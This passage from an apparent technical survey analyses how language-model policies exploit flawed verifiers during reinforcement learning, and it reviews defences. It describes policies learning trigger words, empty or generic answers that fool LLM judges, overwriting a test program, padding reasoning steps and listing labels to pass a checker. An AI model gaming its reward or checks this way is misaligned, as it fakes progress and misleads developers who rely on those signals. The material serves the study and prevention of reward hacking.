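
The corrections in the previous section assume that error rates stay roughly constant, but the false positive rate rises once the policy learns to trigger false positives. The overall error rate before training doesn't show whether this will happen, because it doesn't separate errors the policy can learn to repeat from those it can't.

### How a false positive becomes a target

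A policy can learn to exploit a false positive only if it first writes the text that triggers it by chance, after which rewards make that text more common. Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a verifier that accepted any output containing "python". The model never wrote the word during training, and its accuracy rose much as it did with a correct verifier.

A policy can learn to exploit the verifier from solutions it imitates before reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Khalifa and colleagues on a task in which the policy could overwrite the program that tested its answers. Six models were first trained to imitate another model's solutions, 1.2% of which used this exploit. Two of the six began to use it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. Without the imitation stage, two of eight models still found the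 exploit, but their true reward only stalled. Selecting the solutions to imitate by their true reward eliminated the hacking learned through imitation.

The strength of the update depends on the rest of the group. In GRPO, a wrong solution with the trigger has an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only one of eight that the verifier accepts, as in the earlier example, but only +0.38 if six of the others are correct. The trigger is therefore reinforced seven times as strongly on a problem that the policy cannot yet solve.

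Once every solution in a group contains the trigger, the group no longer produces an update. The policy's remaining abilities then depend on the behaviour it learned along with the trigger.

### An arithmetic task with planted errors

Egashira and colleagues studied this process on a task where they could calculate the true reward of every solution. Each problem is a sum of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, sampling four solutions to each of 64 new problems per step, and added one kind of error at a time to an otherwise correct verifier.

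The table shows the share of solutions that were right on 500 new problems after training.

| Verifier | Outcome | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | – | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Correct | Normal learning | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | Delay | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | Delay | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Delay | 85.2% | 93.0% |
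| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | Plateau | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | Plateau | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | Collapse | 0.6% | 2.0% |

In a *delay*, the true reward rises more slowly but ends close to its normal level. Training can end before it reaches that level. When the verifier rejected half of OLMo3-7B's correct answers at random, the model was still 13.5 points behind at the end of training.

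Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. At first it rejected almost every correct answer, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models went on to improve at arithmetic because a solution still had to be correct to earn a reward, whereas a verifier with false positives also rewards incorrect solutions.

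In a *plateau*, the true reward rises and then levels off too low. With the 10% tolerance, the verifier accepted nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, which left almost no differences in reward to learn from. With "Certainly", the policy put the word at the start of mostly correct solutions, which removed the differences in the same way. Part of the Qwen model's gain in these runs may come from reduced randomness rather than better arithmetic, because the untrained model solved 53.3% of the problems when sampled less randomly, at a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1.

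In a *collapse*, the true reward falls. The verifier rewarded the made-up results that came with "python", so the policy learned to stop calculating. The same three outcomes appeared with three random seeds and with a larger model, OLMo3-32B.

### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between "Certainly" and "python" with a quantity they call *conditional advantage*. For a trigger t, it is

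$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

where S_t is the set of sampled solutions that contain the trigger, and A*_i is the advantage that solution i would have if every label were correct. A positive value means that solutions with the trigger tend to be better than the others for the same problem.

In the group of eight solutions about Natalia's clips, the correct advantages are +1.73 for the two right solutions and −0.58 for the six wrong ones. If a phrase appears in one right and one wrong solution, its conditional advantage is (1.73 − 0.58) / 2, or about +0.58. If it appears only in wrong solutions, its conditional advantage is −0.58.

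To test whether this quantity predicts the outcome, they sampled 9,216 solutions from OLMo3-7B and looked for three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained 51 policies, each with a verifier that accepted any output containing one particular phrase. The table gives four examples.

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
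| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to produce a plateau, whether they were common or rare. As the policy learns to solve the problems, it uses such a phrase more often anyway, and the false positives then remove the remaining signal. The policy trained with "to the result" wrote normal working that used the phrase at each addition.

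For phrases with a negative conditional advantage, the initial frequency determined the outcome. The policy trained with "reason step by" (12.8%) ended up repeating the prompt without answering, while "let me verify" (5.9%) disappeared from the solutions and did no harm. Group size may help explain the difference. If solutions are independent, about 42% of groups of four contain "reason step by", compared with 22% for "let me verify". The labels are correct in all the other groups, and training on those groups favours solutions without the phrase.

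Gupta and Joshi summarise the result by saying that the loss of accuracy follows conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency, but that product does not rank these four runs correctly. It is highest for "to the result", which ended at 0.68, and slightly negative for "let me verify", which ended at 0.89. The sign of the conditional advantage and the initial frequency are more informative when considered separately.

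It is easier to use conditional advantage to explain an exploit than to predict one, because a developer must first know what triggers the flaw. But if an audit reveals a flaw, the developer can use the same sample to estimate how often the policy already triggers it and whether those solutions are better or worse than average.

### Why the initial error rate misleads

A verifier that accepts fewer wrong answers can still produce a worse policy. Egashira and colleagues kept only one side of the tolerance around the right answer, so that the verifier accepted near misses only above it or only below it. This lowered the initial false-positive rate, since every answer that the one-sided verifier accepted would also have passed the two-sided one. Yet the policies ended with a lower true reward, and the difference was largest for OLMo3-7B.

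Suppose the right answer is 100 and the policy's answers spread evenly from 95 to 105. A verifier that accepts everything from 90 to 110 gives them all full reward, so the policy has no incentive to be more precise, but also none to shift its answers away from 100. A verifier that accepts only 100 to 110 rejects half of them. The policy can then get more reward by shifting its answers to between 100 and 110, which makes them 5 too high on average.

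The same flaw can also affect policies differently. Accepting near misses caused accuracy to plateau for the two base models, but for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, accuracy fell over the run at every tolerance tried except the smallest, one part in ten thousand. That model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them provided little training signal for improvement.

Some false positives are hard to exploit. When the verifier accepted any solution whose length fell within a certain interval, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and the only harm was slower learning. An interval around 300 tokens did more harm, probably because solutions settled near that length even with a correct verifier. Gupta and Joshi cite a natural example from programming, in which incomplete tests accepted some wrong programs. The flaw raised the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly affected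 accuracy on other tests, and the false positives did not spread over 800 steps.

A trigger that works only some of the time is also less dangerous. When "python" earned a false reward 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and the Qwen run began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the trigger at all. This may be because a made-up answer with the trigger earns only 0.8 or 0.5 on average, while a policy that has learned the arithmetic earns about 0.86 or more by solving the problems. This explanation is more likely than Gupta and Joshi's, which is a low conditional advantage, because conditional advantage uses correct labels and so does not depend on how often the trigger works.

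### Rule-based, generative and discriminative verifiers

Verifiers used in practice have unintended flaws. Huang and colleagues compared rule-based checkers with two kinds of language-model verifier for training on mathematics. *Generative* verifiers write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and *discriminative* verifiers give the verdict directly. The researchers estimated the true reward at each checkpoint by having GPT-4o judge sampled solutions to 1,000 training problems.

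The rule-based checker was safe in training on mathematics, where the observed reward stayed close to the estimated true reward. But such checkers also rejected many right answers, accepting 78% to 95% of them in the mathematics audit described earlier and only 35% to 58% on general science questions.

The policy exploited the generative verifier R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B after about 450 steps. The observed reward rose sharply while the true reward fell, because the policy had learned to give meaningless answers, some only a single character long, that the verifier accepted.

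The same verifier failed sooner on other data. On the Skywork-OR1 mathematics problems, the two rewards diverged after about 400 steps, and the policy's best average score on six benchmarks was 55.5, compared with 58.7 with the rule-based checker alone. On general science questions, the rewards diverged after about 200 steps, and the best score on a science test was 35.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 36.4%. These scores are from the best checkpoint of each run, so the last checkpoint may have scored lower.

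The policy did not exploit the discriminative verifier xVerify-3B in a run of 550 steps. The observed reward never exceeded the estimated true reward by more than 0.004, and accuracy on AIME 2024 was highest at the end of the run.

Huang and colleagues also tested the verifiers directly with 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative answers to 471 problems. The table shows the average share of these answers that each verifier accepted, alongside its behaviour in training on DeepScaleR.

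| Second check | Bad answers accepted | Exploited in training? |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B (generative) | 18.8% | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (generative, untrained) | 12.3% | No |
| general-verifier (generative) | 7.7% | No |
| xVerify-3B (discriminative) | 0.4% | No |

The policy exploited only the most vulnerable verifier, although two others also had clear weaknesses. The policy may have been too weak to find these weaknesses, as Huang and colleagues suggest, or it may just not have found them in one run. A stronger policy or a longer run could lead to exploitation, so one run without it is weak evidence that a verifier is safe.

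### When the policy stops answering

Large judges can fail too. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the answers of a much smaller policy, Qwen2.5-7B. The 30,000 training questions covered many subjects, and the judge could see the reference answers. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, the policy wrote only a generic opening to a solution, using the same one 94% of the time. The judge marked about 90% of these responses as correct.

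Zhao and colleagues then measured how often various models accepted content-free responses on five sets of questions, three of them mathematical. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted 67% on average, while the 7-billion-parameter version accepted 13%. This may be because larger models tend to solve the problem themselves and then compare their own answer, instead of the policy's, with the reference.

The effect of removing the question from the judge's prompt supports this explanation. The larger model's acceptance rate fell from 88% to zero on GSM8K and from 79% to 3% on MATH, but only from 62% to 50% on one set of general reasoning questions. The change is easy to make and seems well suited to mathematics, but it can create false negatives when the meaning of an answer depends on the question. For example, if the reference is 180 minutes, an answer of 3 is right only if the question asked for hours.

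Having the judge reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts was unreliable. It lowered the larger model's acceptance rate from 67% to 51% but raised the smaller model's from 13% to 40%. If the same flaw affects most verdicts, voting cannot remove it.

### Retraining the judge

A developer can train the judge to reject empty or unfinished answers by adding examples of them, labelled as incorrect, to its training data. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions, had a model write solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each. They added these to an existing set of 160,000 labelled answers and trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on the combined set. It accepted 0.1% of content-free responses on average, and its verdicts matched human judgments about as well as those of other good judges.

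Training on the original 160,000 answers already provided most of the protection. On average, a judge of the same size trained only on those answers accepted 1.1% of the test responses overall and at most 0.1% on each of the three mathematics sets. The truncated answers mainly helped on general questions. Because the tests used fixed responses, they do not show whether a policy could find other responses that the new judge accepts.

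Gupta and Joshi describe a test that Li, Wu and Liu ran during training. With the original judge, five of ten GRPO runs on MATH collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs and within about 170 steps. The runs differed only in random seed, so one healthy run would have been weak evidence that the judge was reliable. Li, Wu and Liu then retrained the judge on inputs it had wrongly accepted. The average number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses across two datasets recurred.

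This is direct evidence that retraining can prevent a collapse, but it covers only one pairing of policy and judge. A search also found new inputs that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. A developer should therefore expect to keep retraining the judge on the policy's latest wrong answers, especially when the policy becomes stronger.

Retraining may be unnecessary for empty outputs, because a one-line rule can reject them before they reach the judge. Empty outputs made up 88% of the false positives in the original experiment.

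### Discriminative verifiers

The run with xVerify-3B is the best evidence for choosing a discriminative verifier, which gives its verdict without reasoning first. Huang and colleagues argue that text in the policy's answer can steer a generative verifier's reasoning. They also suggest that training on verdicts alone teaches a discriminative verifier to ignore irrelevant features of an answer.

Leaving out written reasoning does not by itself make a verifier robust. The general models that Zhao and colleagues tested also had to answer only "yes" or "no", and several accepted most of the empty responses. Like the more robust judges in that study, xVerify was trained on many labelled answers with direct verdicts. The verifier that failed in training on mathematics had learned from about 20,000 examples based on real solutions to 1,000 problems, and these examples probably included few meaningless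 answers.

A difference in inputs may also have contributed to that failure. Huang and colleagues gave the original question to their trained verifiers but not to the untrained ones, and the tests with empty responses suggest that including the question can increase false positives. This cannot fully explain the failure, because general-verifier also received the question and was not exploited.

The evidence from training comes from one run with one 7-billion-parameter policy. A discriminative verifier can also be too strict, as xVerify-8B was on the expert-level mathematics questions described earlier, but in training, strictness usually does less harm than false positives that the policy can exploit.

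### Rules first

When a model re-checks answers that a rule-based checker has rejected, the policy can still exploit the model. A meaningless answer fails the rule-based check and then goes to the model, which is how the policy exploited R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B.

Rules can also protect the second check by filtering the answers that reach it. A developer could require answers to be readable by a mathematics parser and to have the expected type, such as a number or a set. This would have blocked the long meaningless answers and most of the single characters in that run. It would not block a plausible wrong answer, and an overly strict filter would bring back the false negatives that the second check was meant to fix.

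A policy can also exploit a rule-based checker that tests the wrong thing. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic task in which the policy had to find a general rule, but the checker tested only whether its output gave the right label for each example. The policy learned to list the labels, and the observed and true rewards diverged from about step 250. A checker that also tested the output on equivalent versions of the problem kept the difference between the two rewards near zero. A mathematics checker that reads only the final answer has a similar weakness. Rewarding individual steps can reduce it, but the policy can learn to exploit the step scores too.

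### A trusted verifier at intervals

If a reliable verifier is too expensive to use on every training step, a developer can use it on some steps and a cheaper one on the rest. Egashira and colleagues tested this on their arithmetic task, using the exact answer checker as the reliable verifier. Using it on every tenth step mostly removed the plateaus, and the runs looked only delayed. With the "python" trigger, using it on every tenth step slowed the collapse only slightly, but using it on every second step prevented the collapse.

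In most of these runs, the policy still learned to use the trigger, but it combined the trigger with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier then accepted every solution and stopped affecting the updates, so the policy learned only on the trusted steps. This works for a trigger such as "Certainly", which can start a correct solution.

A collapse is harder to stop because the behaviour that comes with the trigger conflicts with solving the problem. The nine updates between trusted steps push the policy towards made-up results. Once all four solutions to a problem are wrong, even a trusted step produces no update to correct the policy. Trusted checks are therefore likely to help most early in a run, while the policy still solves some problems.

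Using the trusted verifier at every second step may not be worthwhile. In a 500-step run, this schedule requires 250 trusted steps. A 250-step run with the trusted verifier alone would need the same number of expensive checks and half as many solutions, and it would never reward the trigger. Egashira and colleagues do not compare the two. Alternation makes more sense with one trusted step in ten, which saves many more of the expensive checks, but that schedule did not prevent the collapse.

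For mathematics with reference answers, a strict rule-based checker could serve as a fairly trusted verifier and would need almost no compute. A developer could use rules alone on some training steps and add the model's second check on the others. On the rules-only steps, meaningless answers would receive no reward, but some correct answers would also be rejected. Like most defences of this kind, this combination still needs to be tested during training. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested defences against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

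## Using rewards for individual reasoning steps

Even a perfect answer check rewards solutions that reach the correct answer through unsound reasoning, and it gives GRPO nothing to learn from when every attempt at a problem fails. Scoring individual steps could help with both problems, but the scores usually come from a learned model, which the policy can exploit just as it can exploit a model that judges final answers.

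### What an answer check misses

GRPO gives every token in a solution the same advantage, whatever the quality of the step it belongs to. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this misjudges a step. They sampled 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B and had a language model judge each step. In solutions with a right answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and training would have rewarded them. In solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were right, and training would have penalised them. These errors partly cancel, but only over many samples, because sound steps appear more often in solutions that succeed.

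Groups with no right solution are also common. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in MATH and 82.9% of those in the harder DAPO-MATH set. After one pass of GRPO, the shares were still 39.9% and 78.2%. A 7-billion-parameter model did only slightly better.

For proofs, there is often no final answer to check at all.

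### Training a process reward model

A process reward model takes a problem and a partial solution and scores the latest step. Developers usually build one by replacing the last layer of a language model with a layer that outputs a single number, then training the model on steps labelled right or wrong.

The labels can come from people. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained their model on PRM800K, a public set of human step labels. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of those labels are wrong.

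Automatic labels are cheaper. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) cut each solution off after every step and had a model complete it eight times. They labelled the step correct if any completion reached the right answer. This rule can label a wrong step correct, because the model may recover from the mistake. If it recovers in 10% of its attempts, a wrong step has a 57% chance of being labelled correct after eight completions.

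During training, the policy receives each step's score at the end of that step. Reinforcement learning conventionally credits each token with the sum of all the rewards that follow it, so using the scores without further changes means adding them up.

### Why adding up scores pays for useless steps

Suppose a process reward model gives 0.9 to each correct step and 0.1 to each wrong one. One solution to the problem about Natalia's clips correctly halves 48 and adds the sales for the two months. Another mistakenly doubles 48 in its second step. Either solution can continue with ten harmless steps, such as restating that Natalia sold 48 clips in April.

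| Solution | Sum of scores | Minimum score |
|---|---|---|
| Right, two steps | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Right, with ten useless steps added | 10.8 | 0.9 |
| Wrong, two steps | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Wrong, with ten useless steps added | 10.0 | 0.1 |

When the step rewards are summed, the padded wrong solution scores far higher than the short right one. Adding a reward for the right answer does not necessarily fix this. Gao and colleagues gave the answer check a weight of 5, which would raise the short right solution only to 6.8. The policy can keep adding steps to increase the sum, so no fixed bonus for the answer is safe. The minimum step reward doesn't change when harmless steps are added.

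Gao and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO. One trained policy, asked for the tenth term of a sequence, wrote a long series of steps that ended in single words such as "ready" and "nothing". The process reward model gave some of these steps scores of only 0.12 or 0.13, but any positive score adds to the total, which reached 146.

They tested two fixes. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each step's score and sets any positive result to zero, so only steps that score below the threshold are penalized. *Delta* rewards a step with its own score minus the next step's score. For every step except the last, the rewards from that step onward add up to its own score, however many steps follow. The table shows accuracy on MATH.

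| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90% |
| Answer check alone | 30.58% |
| Answer check and summed step scores, after the first of five passes | 11.16% |
| Answer check and Clip | 30.30% |
| Answer check and Delta | 30.68% |
| Answer check, Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

The repairs prevented the collapse, but the best combination beat the answer check by less than a point. Gao and colleagues saw gains in nearly all their comparisons across six models, so the benefit is probably real, though small. Some simpler repairs failed. Normalising the step scores only delayed the damage, and accuracy fell from 29.66% after two passes to 12.36% after five. In tests, a fixed penalty per step could still leave an artificially padded solution with a higher reward than the unpadded one.

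### Taking the minimum

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum in a method called PURE. Every step up to and including the worst one is credited with the worst step's score, and later steps get no credit. To implement this without rewriting the training code, they rescale each score r_i in a solution of n steps:

$$r_i^* = \frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(-r_j/T)}\; r_i$$

The fraction gives the lowest score the largest weight. With their setting of T = 0.1, the wrong step in the two-step solution above gets 99.97% of the weight. The rescaled scores add up to about 0.10, and the ten useless steps barely change that total.

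With summed scores, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 its average over five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Besides padding, the policy learned to plan without solving anything, because the process reward model scored planning steps higher than attempts to carry out the plan. With the minimum score instead, training stayed stable for over 200 steps.

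The policy trained on step scores alone reached an average of 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for answer checks alone. Combining step scores with answer checks on only a tenth of the problems gave 53.3%. But most of this gain comes from AMC 2023, a set of 40 problems on which the combined run scored 82.5% and the other two scored 60.0%. Without that set, the combined run leads answer checks alone by only 0.6 points. The gains on two other base models, 3.8 and 2.7 points, are spread more evenly over the benchmarks and are better evidence that the combination helps. All these figures come from the best checkpoint of each run.

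Using the minimum step score removes the incentive to add steps, but it also encourages very short solutions, because each additional step is another chance for a low score. Around training step 270, the policy trained on step scores alone began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or an empty text. This kind of process reward model scores each step without access to what follows, so it scores a harmless opening the same way even when that opening is the entire answer. Cheng and colleagues saw this collapse in every run without answer checks. The runs with reference answers for 10% of the problems avoided it, because an empty response never matches a reference answer.

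The choice of baseline also matters. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted an average reward at each step, solutions with more steps lost more reward, and the policy learned to write its whole solution as a single step.

### Do the scores track valid reasoning?

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, ICML 2026) tested several open process reward models. Rephrasing existing solutions usually changed their scores by less than 0.1, so the scores seemed robust to style. They were less reliable on logic, as inserting a false assumption into a solution lowered the score from the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model by only 0.15 on average.

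They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems, using step scores as the only reward. When they used the smaller Skywork model's score for the last step, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%, or about one problem in 30.

To see what the policy had learned, they rephrased its solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the untrained policy and 0.641 for the trained one, and rephrasing lowered the trained policy's score to 0.472. This removed 43% of the gain from training (0.169 of 0.395).

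Rephrasing removed 43% of the reward gain, which suggests that training found phrasings that the process reward model overvalues and that ordinary solutions seldom contain. It is less clear how much of the remaining 57% reflects better reasoning. Accuracy hardly rose, so much of that 57% may have come from elaborate, wrong solutions. The 43% figure also comes from one small policy and one process reward model, and the earlier rephrasing test used a larger Skywork model.

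Training with a process reward model from the Qwen family, using the minimum step score as the reward, gave a result closer to what Cheng and colleagues had seen. Within about 100 training steps, the policy wrote only a sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, which earned a reward of 1.0 with zero accuracy. Before training, the Qwen model had looked more secure than the small Skywork model. When Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100-token sequences that would raise the scores of flawed solutions, they raised the Skywork model's average from 0.24 to 0.95 but could not raise the Qwen model's at all.

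These tests were severe because the problems were far too hard for the policy to have much chance of earning reward through correct reasoning, and there was no answer check to limit exploitation. They show that a policy can exploit these scores, but they don't establish whether it would do so when the scores supplement a working answer check.

### Consulting step scores only when every attempt fails

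Agrawal and colleagues tested step scores from a process reward model as a supplement to answer checks. They first used the step scores alone, rewarding each solution with the product of its scores. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained this way scored 31.16% on GSM8K, compared with 71.11% for a separate model trained with answer checks. Step scores rose rapidly during such training while correctness stayed flat. A second process reward model, not used in training, gave the resulting solutions very low scores.

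The damage almost disappeared with the 7-billion-parameter policy, which scored 92.00% with the product and 92.33% with answer checks. Size may explain this, but Agrawal and colleagues also trained the larger policy through a small set of added parameters, which could have limited how much its behavior changed.

Their remedy is a gate that selects the update according to which answers in a group are correct. If the group contains both right and wrong answers, the update is ordinary GRPO. If every answer is wrong, the process reward model supplies the reward, and if every answer is right, there is no update. Adding this gate to the product reward was enough to restore GSM8K accuracy to 71.00%. The policy can still exploit the step scores on problems it cannot solve, but those scores are not used if any attempt in the group succeeds.

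VeriGate, the full method, also changes how the step scores are used in the update. It credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, then subtracts the mean of these sums over all steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the resulting advantages do not change if the policy finds a trick that shifts or rescales all the sums for a problem equally.

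However, this doesn't cover the case where only some of the solutions are padded. Suppose two wrong solutions have steps that all score 0.5, and one has two steps while the other has six. Adding the scores from each step to the end gives 1.0 and 0.5 for the short solution, and 3.0 down to 0.5 for the long one. The mean of all eight sums is 1.5, so the update makes both steps of the short solution less probable and the first three steps of the long one more probable, although every step is equally good. The gate probably does more than the normalisation to limit this. Without the gate, accuracy on the AMC competition problems was 7.2% instead of 27.7%.

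Averaged over six benchmarks, VeriGate beat GRPO by 3.0 points with the smaller policy and 1.6 with the larger one. The improvements of 20% and 12% in the abstract are relative, which gives a lot of weight to small absolute gains on hard benchmarks. With the smaller policy, VeriGate beat Dr. GRPO, which needs no process reward model, by 1.2 points.

### Grading whole proofs

DeepSeek avoided learned rewards for reasoning in *DeepSeek-R1* because of reward hacking, and Cheng and colleagues note that the company listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. Later in 2025, it returned to a learned judge for proofs, which cannot be graded by checking a final answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model to write proofs in ordinary language while a second model grades each proof as a whole. The second model gives 1 for a complete and rigorous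 proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatally flawed one.

Shao and colleagues trained a verifier by rewarding it for matching the grades mathematicians had given to a set of proofs. But the verifier could give a bad proof the right grade while inventing the faults it listed. They therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the listed faults exist and justify the grade, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the criticisms, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 without any loss of grading accuracy.

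The model that writes proofs must also grade its own work. Its reward is 0.76 times the verifier's grade, plus 0.24 times a score for the accuracy and quality of its self-assessment. A worthless proof can earn 0.24 if the model accurately describes it as worthless, but earns nothing if the model presents it as perfect. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. This reward encourages the model to look for faults before it submits a proof.

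Shao and colleagues retrained the verifier as the proofs improved, because their errors became harder to find. They collected new proofs and ran many independent checks on each. They labelled a proof faulty if enough checks found faults that the meta-verifier confirmed, and correct if no check found a valid fault. They set aside the unclear cases or sent them to experts, and used the rest for retraining. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

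With heavy computation at test time, the final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results do not depend on the verifier's judgement. These results show that a policy can learn a great deal from a learned grader that developers keep updating. Shao and colleagues do not report a run with a fixed verifier or without the meta-verifier, so it is unclear how much each safeguard contributed.

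### Rubrics written for each problem

A rubric lists what a sound solution to a particular problem must do, such as check that a divisor is not zero. Comparing a solution with this list is easier for a judge than finding every possible error unaided.

Mang and colleagues found many correct answers with unsound reasoning and tried to prevent them by rewarding sound reasoning. They used Gemini-2.5-Pro to write a rubric for each training problem and trained a model with 4 billion parameters to grade solutions against it from 0 to 10. This grader detected correct answers with unsound reasoning with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.69, compared with 0.38 for a process reward model and 0.55 for a language model given a general list of faults. Still, 17.6% of the solutions to which the rubric grader gave full marks were unsound.

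They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 200 steps with this grade in place of the answer check. Given 1,024 attempts per problem, the policy found at least one valid solution for 62.6% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 26.7% after training on answers alone. "Miracle steps", in which a correct result appears without a derivation, fell from 175 to 50 across the tests. Harmless slips became more common, probably because the solutions were longer.

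Gemini also judged which solutions counted as valid, so the policy could have learned Gemini's preferences rather than sound reasoning. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with human ones and found good agreement and no bias towards the rubric-trained policy. The grader stayed fixed during training, and 200 training steps may have been too few for the policy to find the grader's weaknesses. In the runs by Cheng and colleagues, the empty answers appeared only after step 270.

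Giving a whole solution a single rubric grade can also reward a model for appearing careful. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Rubrics as Rewards, an earlier method that grades this way, and found that its solutions to AIME 2025 problems averaged 25 self-correcting phrases each, up from 0.9 before training. About 48% of the solutions looped, often rewriting and re-checking the same work.

Their own method has a judge assign each rubric item to the step it concerns. The method then adds up the points for each step, compares them with the points for the same-numbered step in the other solutions, and adds the result to the ordinary advantage from the answer check. The looping rate fell to 26.5%. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 72.5%, versus 69.0% for the whole-solution rubric and 67.3% for DAPO with answer checks. For Qwen3-32B, the corresponding figures were 75.8%, 73.1% and 72.3%.

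Normalising the scores step by step was essential, because without it the policy put the whole solution into one step and average accuracy fell to 56.8%. This method compares steps by their position, which is crude, since the third step of one solution may serve a quite different purpose from the third step of another. Keeping the rubric score separate from the answer reward limits the effect of exploiting the rubric. Xie and colleagues also argue that it removes the incentive to do so, but a solution that earns undeserved rubric points still gets a higher advantage.

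### When step rewards repay their risk

If a policy sometimes solves its training problems and a program can check the answers, step scores are optional. In most of the comparisons above, adding them to answer checks gained between one and five points, while using them alone ranged from harmless to severely damaging. A developer who wants those points should keep the answer check in the reward and limit how much reward extra steps can add.

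The case for using step scores on failed groups is uncertain. Agrawal and colleagues found that a strong process reward model separated right from wrong solutions fairly well on MATH-500 but much less well on DAPO-MATH, so the gate relies on the process reward model for the kind of problem where it is less reliable. When they trained only on problems that the policy had always failed, correctness on those problems stayed close to zero, with or without step scores. If the policy has any chance of success, more attempts are a safer way to get a signal. Step scores make more sense for problems that the policy never solves, though a developer could also leave those problems out until the policy improves.

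Learned grading is easier to justify for proofs, or when the purpose of training is valid reasoning rather than right answers, because checking the final answer does not show whether the reasoning is valid. The developer must then also maintain the grader. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that a process reward model trained once becomes less accurate as the policy changes. They also describe a model trained with rubrics on medical tasks, where a weak judge became steadily worse as the share of newly credited rubric items that were wrong grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. A developer who cannot retrain the grader can keep the run short and have people read a sample of the highest-scoring solutions before extending it.

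## Training on majority-vote labels without an answer key

Without reference answers for a checker or labelled examples for a learned grader, a developer can still make labels by sampling many solutions to each problem from the policy and treating the most common final answer as correct. This works because wrong solutions tend to give different answers, while correct solutions give the same one. But the most common answer can be wrong, in which case training rewards the policy for its own mistake.

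### From votes to pairs and rewards

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used votes to build DPO pairs in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*. Llama-3-8B wrote eight solutions to each problem. The chosen solution had the answer with the most votes, and the rejected one had the answer with the fewest. In the first round, they used a problem only if the winning answer had at least half the votes. They also weighted each pair's loss by the difference in votes divided by the number of solutions, so a pair whose answers had six votes and one vote had a weight of 5/8.

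Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 41.2% to 63.9% in two rounds, compared with 64.3% for similar training with correct answers. However, Prasad and colleagues used about 800 problems with known answers to choose the vote threshold and the best checkpoint, so some known answers still guided the training. The policy's answers also became more uniform with each round, so the researchers had to sample eight more solutions at a higher temperature to find ones to reject.

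*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, uses GRPO to train a policy on the test problems themselves, without their answers. The policy writes 64 solutions to each problem, and the most common answer becomes the label. GRPO then trains the policy on 32 of those solutions, with a reward of 1 for each whose answer matches the label. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. After training, its solutions were more accurate on average than the untrained model's majority answers, so the policy learned more than to repeat those answers.

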